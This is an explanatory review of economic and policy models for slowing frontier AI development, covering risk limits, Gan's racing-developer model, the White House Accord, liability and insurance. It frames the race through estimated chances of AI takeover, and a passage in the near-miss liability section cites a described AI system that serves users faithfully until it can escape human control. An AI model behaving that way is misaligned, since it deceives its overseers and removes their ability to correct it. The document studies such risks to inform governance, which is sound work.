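The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out several ways for the US government to slow AI development. Under the one the project considers ideal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and hold each company below a limit, which would change developers' incentives.

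The worked example covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With outside assessment and a limit on risk, the chance falls to about 40% while America stays ahead of China. For three leading companies, the project converts this lower figure to an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

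The project gives no calculation for the 75% or the 40%. It offers the figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which builds a set of equations on the example, also calls them judgments. It reports that the median forecasts for this period in the project's model range from 9 to 18 months, so the example is at the slow end. The same forecasts give a 10% chance that the period lasts at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

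The 1% does roughly follow from the other figures. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and the chance of at least one takeover is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

The same calculation puts the full-speed risk at about 2.5% per company per month. But it still uses an 18-month takeoff period, even though the rule is meant to slow companies down. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped. If the companies used the full year and the takeoff period lasted 30 months, a monthly risk of 1% per company would add up to about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6%.

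A limit on risk, unlike a limit on speed, would let a company move faster by showing that its system was safe. This would give the company an incentive to pay for closer monitoring or choose a design that was easier to understand. All the companies might even agree to use a less efficient but safer method, since this would lower the estimated risk for each of them.

It would also give them a reason to pressure the assessors. The project expects this and admits that it is hard to build an institution that can resist such pressure. A government could also abuse the system by demanding harsh assessments of a company it disliked. Rules about how companies divide their computing power would be easier to check, but would slow both safe and dangerous work.

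### Can talk of a race cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. If people believe they are in a race, they have a reason to cut corners on safety and less reason to talk to their rivals. *AI 2027* is open to this objection because an official who reads that a two-month lead could decide control of the future may conclude that the country should hurry.

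In the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, each state does what it expects the other to do, so a widely read story could tip both towards racing. If the same story is also a credible warning that racing ends in disaster, it could move them out of the range in which both always race, by making them see catastrophe as worse.

There is some evidence that words alone can change behaviour. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a game in which each player earned more by betraying the other. About two-thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game, but only about one-third did when they called it the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were identical. Governments have more time and advice than these students had, so the effect on them could be much smaller. Still, Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped speed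 up the American build-up.

The evidence that warnings prompt coordination is mostly that coordination came soon after warnings. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Soon afterwards, according to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The signatories had also watched their own systems improve that year, so we can't tell from the letter what any scenario contributed.

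Researchers could separate the two effects with an experiment. They could give officials the same warning in two versions, with and without a rival close behind, and compare how many in each group would support a pause. A third group that read neither version would show whether the warning had any effect.

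## A 2026 model of three competing AI developers

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, three companies going at full speed get through the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The example doesn't explain why they would hurry when a catastrophe would ruin them too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used the project's figures to calculate how much each company would have to gain from speed to behave that way. In the paper's main scenario, the companies themselves would do better to take 69 months, provided that a rule held all three to the slower pace.

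### From computing power to catastrophe

Each developer in the model divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The safety share is fixed, so any computing power a developer takes from capability research goes to customers. Developers therefore choose only how fast to go, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, which chose how careful to be. Each developer picks one capability research share, x, and keeps it for the whole period.

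Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. If K is a developer's total computing power, capability rises each month by

F′ = φ(F) × √(xK).

K doubles every six months whatever the developers do. φ(F), which measures how much the current AI helps with research, grows tenfold between the start and the finish. Because of the square root, halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22. Progress also speeds up. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes 15 months and the second takes three.

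Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows by 0.086 a month at the 5% safety share. Raising that share to 20% would make S grow only one and a half times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in use, and it accumulates with every month of use. The second is the danger of training a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability rises, regardless of how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers. A year of research adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

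A developer that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at that level. In the main scenario, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm of the extra time.

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

An H of 1.39 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. H can exceed 1 because it is a sum of rates, not a probability. Halving it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 50%, not 37.5%. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, or the last three months.

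### Two reasons to hurry

A developer that gets through the period safely has a business worth B. One of the three also wins a prize worth 3B for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves the odds. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out everything for all three. Each developer's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−0.0025T) × (B + p × 3B),

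where T is the number of months it takes, p is its chance of winning the prize and H is now the average of the three developers' cumulative hazards. The middle term means that money loses 0.25% of its value for every month of waiting.

Suppose B is $100 billion, an invented figure. When the three developers are level, each expects $200 billion if there is no catastrophe, from its own business plus a third of the $300 billion prize. Suppose also that all three put 50% of their computing power into research, and one considers slowing down enough to arrive a month later. Its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 31.7%, which would cost it $5 billion, and the wait would cost another $0.5 billion. Slowing down would also lower its own cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Because its hazard makes up only a third of the average, the extra safety would be worth about 2.75% of $200 billion, or $5.5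 billion. This gain only just covers the $5.5 billion cost, so the developer has no reason to slow down.

If all three developers took the extra month, none would fall behind the others. Each would gain $16.5 billion from the extra safety and lose $0.5 billion by waiting.

The example contains both of the distortions in Gan's model. The contest rewards each developer for arriving before the others, although the prize is the same size whoever wins it. The hazard externality lets each developer count only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the industry. With N developers, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month would cut its cumulative hazard by at least

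N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the loss from waiting (0.25% per month), π is the prize's share of everything at stake (half, with three developers), and κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds (0.075 per month). With three developers, this hurdle is 0.0825. For a common rule that binds all of them and maximises their joint profit, the hurdle is r, or 0.0025, 33 times lower.

### Removing one distortion at a time

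Gan also calculated what would happen with only one of the distortions. The table gives the results for three developers.

| Distortions present | Hurdle for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
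| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

In the model, moving from a race to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 5.8%. The contest's share of that drop depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the drop. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the drop to the contest. The average of the two shares is 65%.

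The order in which the distortions are removed matters because they multiply each other. The common rule's hurdle is 0.0025, which the externality multiplies by 3 and the contest by 11. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger reacts three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including the gain in the contest. Removing either distortion first therefore also removes part of the other's effect, and that part is counted toward the one removed first. Attributing 91% of the avoidable risk to competition depends on removing competition first, which gives it the largest share.

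If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if counted first and 20% if counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

A common rule that adds more than four years also assumes that nobody else is racing. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, roughly America's estimated lead over China, the best result is a 30-month period with a 47% chance of catastrophe. That 47% is probably a fairer comparison with 75%, since a government is unlikely to hold its companies back for longer than its lead.

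### More rivals, shared findings and holding back alone

Adding developers makes each of them race harder. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. Gan also tried giving each developer its own fixed hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three developers and drops slightly at four, so the research share can fall. Total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

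A developer that uses 95% of its computing power for research and 5% for safety has none left for customers. A real company would lose its income long before reaching that split, but the model's payoff doesn't include customers' payments. The results for four or more developers show the direction of the pressure better than its size.

If every developer published its capability research immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would end. The externality would also disappear, because each developer's research would advance everyone's frontier and each would weigh the whole danger against its own cost of waiting. Developers would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even if no such rule existed. In the 2013 model, openness made close races more dangerous because teams could see each other's capability but couldn't share it, so each could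 still win by taking fewer precautions.

In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A developer that published after six months would keep a six-month lead, and one that kept its best methods private would still have the same reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Gan leaves out this effect, which could easily outweigh the domestic benefit.

A developer that holds back alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, it gives up almost all chance of winning the prize, while its two rivals reduce their research shares only from 50% to 35%. They slow a little because each now has a nearly even chance of winning and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement from a common rule. If the prize were smaller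 than three times the value of a developer's business, rivals would respond to a small cut in one developer's research by increasing their own.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an AI safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Despite its name, the accord covers ordinary AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

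The Accord asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it sets no penalties. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a reason to do this, since each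 gains when another has to slow down. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, so they may have little information to act on.

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

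Gan predicts that the Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its research share. The Accord doesn't change the size of the prize, how much an early arrival improves the odds, or the third of the danger that each company counts, so the hurdle stays at 0.0825.

The Accord could still make the race safer if audits led companies to do more safety work. Gan tested this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into research. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance is 4.1%. Audits that instead made safety research a quarter more productive would lower the chance to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance would end up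 at 66%.

The prediction about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that the Accord's audits affect only safety effort. Real audits might also affect pace. An auditor who found a serious fault could hold up a release, or a board committee could refuse to approve the next training run. An audit might also teach a company how large the hazard is, which developers in Gan's model know from the start. A company that believed the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 25%, and learned that it was 75%, would see nearly five times as much benefit in each month of delay.

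Outside commentators disagree on whether self-regulation is enough. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions of governance open. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" will reduce the risk. Gan's model supports Pascal on race dynamics, but companies can't easily change those dynamics by themselves. An agreement on the pace of research could conflict with competition law, and even the meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

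### How much the assumptions decide

Nobody has measured how much arriving early improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. At that share, a month of delay cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.083, but the cost of waiting and the externality together account for a hurdle of only 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan acknowledges that the choice of 50% as the target largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. The model is therefore better read as an estimate of how strong the contest must be if the other assumptions are right.

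The value of κ depends heavily on the assumed danger. In the 25% version, κ is about 0.01 instead of 0.075. A one-year lead then raises a developer's chance of the prize from 33% to only 36%, compared with 55% in the main scenario. It is hard to see why the market for AI would reward a lead so much less just because the technology is safer. If economists could measure how much past AI releases gained from arriving early, they could tell which version fits better, or whether either does.

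The 75% is only a judgement. For the 25%, Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave that probability for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. Those figures don't assume a race at full speed, so the model's figure should be higher, but Gan's method stops working below about 12%. At 10%, the losses from waiting and the externality are enough to push developers past a 50% research share, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest.

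The method also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same 75% chance is then spread over fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous AI adds more risk. With a nine-month period and a 50% research share, an extra month would add 0.064 of hazard through longer exposure and remove 0.110 through better safety knowledge. With an 18-month period, the figures are 0.026 and 0.108. Slowing down a little therefore reduces the hazard much less in a short takeoff. If its rivals chose 50%, a developer would do better either to slow almost to a halt or to go at full speed, so no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium.

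This is a serious gap, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the full-speed period start at nine months. Gan responds by keeping κ at 0.075 and dropping the 50% target. Developers then put 95% into research when the period is nine or twelve months, and the contest still accounts for about 65% of the avoidable risk on average. At 36 months they put in 33%. In the model, competition therefore still speeds developers up when takeoff is short, although the 50% share no longer holds.

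Two other assumptions make the common rule look better than it probably would be. The slow path works only because safety knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate for almost six years. Gan set that rate using another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research made no progress, developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

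Computing power must also keep doubling every six months. Over 69 months it grows about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of a developer's computing power at the end is more than its entire stock at the start. Funders would have to pay for that growth while capability advanced slowly, and investors in 2026 were already nervous about returns. Even when Gan made computing power double only every 20 months, removing the contest first still closed 89% of the gap.

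The common rule has an omission that works in the opposite direction. It serves the developers and counts neither the public's gains from AI nor its losses in a catastrophe. In the launch example, the public's losses were a hundred times the developer's own, whereas Gan's externality covers only the harm that developers do to each other. Counting the public's losses would make the externality much larger and the contest's share of the blame smaller. Counting the benefits of earlier AI would favor more speed, as would any danger in waiting, which the model sets at zero outside the takeoff period. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological progress can lower total risk when standing still isn't safe.

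### Other models of the same race

Gan's developers can't respond to one another during the race, since each keeps the research share it chose at the start. A voluntary pledge on speed collapses because anyone who breaks it gains and nobody can retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do react to each other, so a pledge has a better chance of holding, as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. The Accord's regular meetings might matter more in their model than in Gan's, especially if the companies used them to show each other their progress.

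Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) is closer to the 2013 model. In it, firms decide once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. The paper's result about the number of firms has the same direction as Gan's, but it comes from splitting a fixed pool of resources, while each new developer in Gan's model brings its own computing power. The fixed pool better represents a merger or a break-up, while Gan's model better represents a newcomer with new money.

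Neither model can be used to predict what would happen if computing power became more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied that question in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where racing developers buy computing power and split it between safety and performance. In their model, a government can change the price of computing power or subsidize safety. Those tools are more practical than a rule about research shares for a regulator that can tax chips but can't observe a company's research.

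### Who should pay for safety research

Gan's companion paper examines whether a regulator that wants more safety research should take the computing power for it from customers or from capability research. It applies the same equations to a single developer, with a limit on how much service customers may lose and a 12-month limit on delay.

A developer can take resources for safety research from customer service or from capability research. Either source directly supports the same amount of safety research, but the side effects differ. Customers get slower or scarcer service now if the resources come from customer service, but advances in capability aren't delayed. Taking resources from capability research delays each advance, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to risk at each capability level. Customers also wait longer for the benefits of the finished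 AI.

Who should give up computing power depends on whether the research computers can switch to serving customers when the takeoff period ends. If they can all switch at once, the customers' share jumps from 45% to 95%. Finishing early is then very valuable, so customers should give up the computing power. If none can switch, delay does customers little harm, and capability research should give some up as well. In the baseline, capability research should contribute if the customers' share after the finish is below 63.5%. Anthropic's filing gives some evidence for both cases. The company describes its computing power as a single pool that it can move between uses, but warns that it might be left with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

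The threshold also depends on the size of the research budget. When research takes a large share, a given cut causes less delay. Above a share of about 64%, capability research becomes the better source of computing even if customers could use all the computing it freed. Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure may include safety work and internal use as well as capability research, so it supports cutting research but is not conclusive.

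Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, about two months' worth. If the regulator imposes most of this loss early, when the knowledge gained can still reduce risk over many dangerous months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. With a larger sacrifice, customers have so little computing power left that each further cut hurts them more, and capability research becomes the less harmful place to take it from. By the time the loss of service reaches 34.5%, taking it from research is less harmful whatever happens to the computers afterwards.

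The calculation assumes a single developer that obeys the regulator, so the 51% is easier to reach than it would be in a race. If a regulator enforced only the safety share on three competing developers, they would shift more of their other computing power into capability research, which would cancel part of the gain. The regulator would also have to monitor the research share, but safety and capability research are difficult to tell apart because work that makes an AI safer can also make it more capable.

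## Customers, courts and insurers as sources of pressure for safety

In Gan's model, competition makes developers less careful, but it can make companies more careful about everyday errors in AI products. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, some may switch to an agency with a better chatbot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this pressure produces.

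### One provider, several firms

In Tsoy's model, one company (the provider) supplies an AI model to several firms that sell similar products. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

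Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines, but they cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b/N^β,

where N is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β is how quickly more data reduces it. With β = 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable cost. Tsoy takes this shape from research on how AI errors fall as training data grows.

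Suppose five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical products) and β = 1. The other figures are invented. Accidents reduce a firm's profit by $400,000 divided by N, where N is the number of examples in thousands, and each thousand examples costs $1,000. The firm's profit is highest with 20,000 examples, which cost $20,000 and leave $20,000 in accident losses.

By Tsoy's formulas, however, 73% of a firm's losses from accidents are business that its rivals gain. The five firms together lose only the other 27%, so they would maximise their combined profit with about 10,400 examples each. Competition makes them buy nearly twice as much safety as a cartel would. If customers' gains from cheaper products also count, the best figure is about 18,400, still slightly less than the firms choose. Including any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for could raise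 it above 20,000.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. With two firms instead of five, each would sell more and have more profit to protect, so each would use about 25,000 examples.

The provider's incentive is weaker. It gains from safety only because a firm with fewer accidents will pay a higher fee, and it shares that gain with the firm. Suppose the provider gets half the gain through a flat subscription. Its data costs $250 per thousand examples but is less relevant to each firm's work, so 100,000 of its examples are worth only 10,000 of a firm's own, and 25,000 are worth 5,000. The provider's data helps all five firms at once, and the industry would do best if the provider collected about 100,000 examples, but it collects about 25,000. The firms would pay for more, but they bargain over the fee only after the provider has decided how much to collect.

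In this example, the provider's shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because each firm adds enough data to reach 20,000. The products can become less safe if the firms rely entirely on the provider.

A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect unless it exceeds 20,000 examples. Above that, the firms buy more data and the provider does at least as much as before. A provider standard of 100,000 examples would save the firms money, but they would cut their own training and stay at 20,000. Only a provider standard above 400,000 would make the products safer. If either standard is too strict, the firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement.

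Making the provider liable may not increase safety. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider without adding any, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. Adding new liability increases safety when training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may mainly make the business less profitable and reduce the incentive to invest in it.

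### Why catastrophes are different

Tsoy's model covers frequent, minor errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It relies on the company losing money when something goes wrong. But a catastrophe might cost the company far less than the harm it causes, because the victims may be third parties, the cause may be hard to trace and, as in Shavell's analysis, a company can't pay more than it owns.

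*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Buyers can switch to a safer product, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. If AI agents from several companies interact and crash a market, the victims may be unable to prove whose agent was responsible.

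A hypothetical example shows how much the limit on payment matters. A company worth $10 billion sells a product that makes 1,000 small errors a year, each doing $10,000 of harm. The product also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Each danger causes $10 million of expected harm a year, and the company could halve either one for $1 million a year.

Halving the errors saves the company $5 million a year in compensation, so it pays for that safeguard. Halving the chance of catastrophe is also worth $5 million a year to society, but it saves the company only $50,000, because the company can't lose more than $10 billion. The company therefore does nothing to reduce that risk.

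Trout offers some evidence that developers neglect rare dangers in this way, including reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said it should be prioritized "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that work on catastrophes is the most neglected, but the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' spending.

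### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A court order to pay would be worthless after such a disaster, as a commentary published by LawAI points out. But some AI systems will first cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In those cases, the court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked.

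Suppose near misses are 200 times as likely as the $1 trillion catastrophe in the example, with a 1 in 500 chance each year. If the court adds $5 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the company expects to pay $10 million a year, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. A $1 million safeguard that halves the chance of both near misses and catastrophes would now save the company $5 million a year, so it buys the safeguard.

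The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. If they were only ten times as likely as the catastrophe, the court would have to charge $100 billion for each. The company could pay only $10 billion, so the safeguard would save it $500,000 and the company would again refuse to adopt it. Weil concedes that the threat of liability works only for disasters linked to smaller, more likely incidents. The most worrying AI systems might not produce such incidents. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control.

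A company could also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the example, this would save it just as much money and remove a useful warning. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that damages should depend on how closely the two risks are linked. A developer would then pay heavily only when the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

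That would require the court to judge the link as well as the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. If jurors put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the damages would rise from $5 billion to $50 billion. Experts' estimates of the chance of a reactor accident in the 1960s differed by far more than a factor of ten.

The proposal would also need changes to American law, which generally requires victims to prove negligence and tightly limits punitive damages. Weil would replace the negligence requirement with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. A February talk by Weil, advertised by Harvard (2026), added a third element, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

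### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers also have reason to prevent the accidents they would pay for. They can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover them or fund safety research. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI. It didn't fund the study, but it would have an interest in the answer.

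Evidence from other industries on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. Insurance seems to reduce the harm from rare disasters such as oil spills, but sometimes seems to increase the harm from frequent, minor pollution. Trout draws on cases like these to identify several conditions for insurance to improve safety, and frontier AI meets few of them so far.

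| Insurers do more to prevent harm when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| They have a few large customers | A handful of companies lead the field |
| They would have to pay for very large losses | Most policies exclude or cap these |
| The law makes liability clear and strict | Victims usually have to prove negligence, and there are almost no precedents |
| The risk changes slowly | The technology changes every few months |
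| They specialise in one industry, or their customers own them | No such insurer covers AI catastrophes |
| They have few competitors that could copy their safety work | Several start-ups and established insurers compete to cover smaller AI risks |

Nuclear power shows what can happen when more of these conditions hold. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin all their reputations. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer (one owned by its customers), which covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. But they did this only after the accident, even though the Price-Anderson Act had already made them share the cost of large accidents. The damaged plant also had liability insurance from a specialist insurer whose inspections Trout considers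 serious, so even good insurance doesn't prevent every accident.

Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main problem for the largest AI developers, despite having expected it to be the main problem in AI. Commercial insurers cover at most about $20 billion for any one company, and a bill of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft. It might have bankrupted Anthropic or OpenAI in 2025, but their revenue has grown enormously since. Trout sees more promise in using insurers to counter other problems caused by the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, the industry's shared reputation, and rivals' ability to copy safety research for free.

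However, $20 billion would cover only 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the company in the earlier example had to buy $20 billion of insurance at a price that matched the risk, it would pay about $200,000 a year. Halving the risk would save it $100,000 in premiums, a tenth of what the safeguard costs. The insurer would have no more reason to pay for the safeguard, since it can't lose more than $20 billion either. Insurance would therefore help prevent the largest disasters mainly if the precautions that prevent a $20 billion disaster also prevent a $1 trillion one, which Trout thinks is at least partly true.

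### What policies covered going into 2026

According to Trout, ordinary business policies covered most of the harm that AI had done by late 2025, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute claims, although courts tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous. Insurers had begun to add exclusions as losses grew. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, and older companies such as Munich Re, were selling separate AI cover, but only for small and medium-sized accidents involving customers.

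Almost every policy excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also capped the payment for any single claim. The economy was therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Anthropic has since also warned about insurance capacity.

Trout wants governments to make the few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover, without the usual exclusions. Developers could not use their own insurance companies, since these would only move the risk within the same business. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6–10% of that amount. Trout expects that none would cover much more than $500 million, although even at 10% a $2 billion policy would cost only $200 million a year. Trout therefore suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer,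 and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. If both plans failed, the insurance requirement could halt frontier development, which Trout does not want.

### Adopting too fast

Companies that use AI also decide how quickly to adopt it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can adopt a new technology while society learns how harmful it is. In the model, the best adoption path is gradual and usually convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Companies that don't bear all the harm don't follow this path and can adopt too fast.

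In a simplified example with invented numbers, a sector would gain $10 billion this year by adopting a technology now. Next year everyone will learn whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 4% chance that it is. If it is, a sector that has already adopted it can't go back and will cause $200 billion of harm. Waiting a year costs $10 billion and avoids $8 billion of expected harm, so adopting now is slightly better. If the sector's companies bear only a tenth of the harm, they count just $0.8 billion of that expected harm, and would still adopt now if the chance of harm were 40%.

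Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly when the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In the example, if the technology became twice as productive by next year, the possible harm would be $400 billion and the expected harm $16 billion. This year's gain would still be $10 billion, so waiting would now be better.

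A single rule for every sector helps but is usually not enough, because the danger differs between, say, hospitals and film studios. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning plus restrictions in particular sectors.

Waiting helps in the example because people learn about the harm without using the technology. If they can learn only by using it, they learn nothing from a year's delay, and a small, reversible trial may be better. Gans (2024) examines how such assumptions change the case for faster or slower adoption.

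### Will organisations be careful anyway?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow even without a tax. In their view, AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, and organisations move slowly where errors have serious consequences. This fits Trout's account of finance, in which unreliable answers have kept language models out of the core activities of many firms. A developer that solved the reliability problem would win those firms as customers, so buyers' caution gives developers an incentive to make their products safer, as in Tsoy's model.

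In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This gap would give organisations a continuing reason for caution, since errors in open-ended work are hard to catch.

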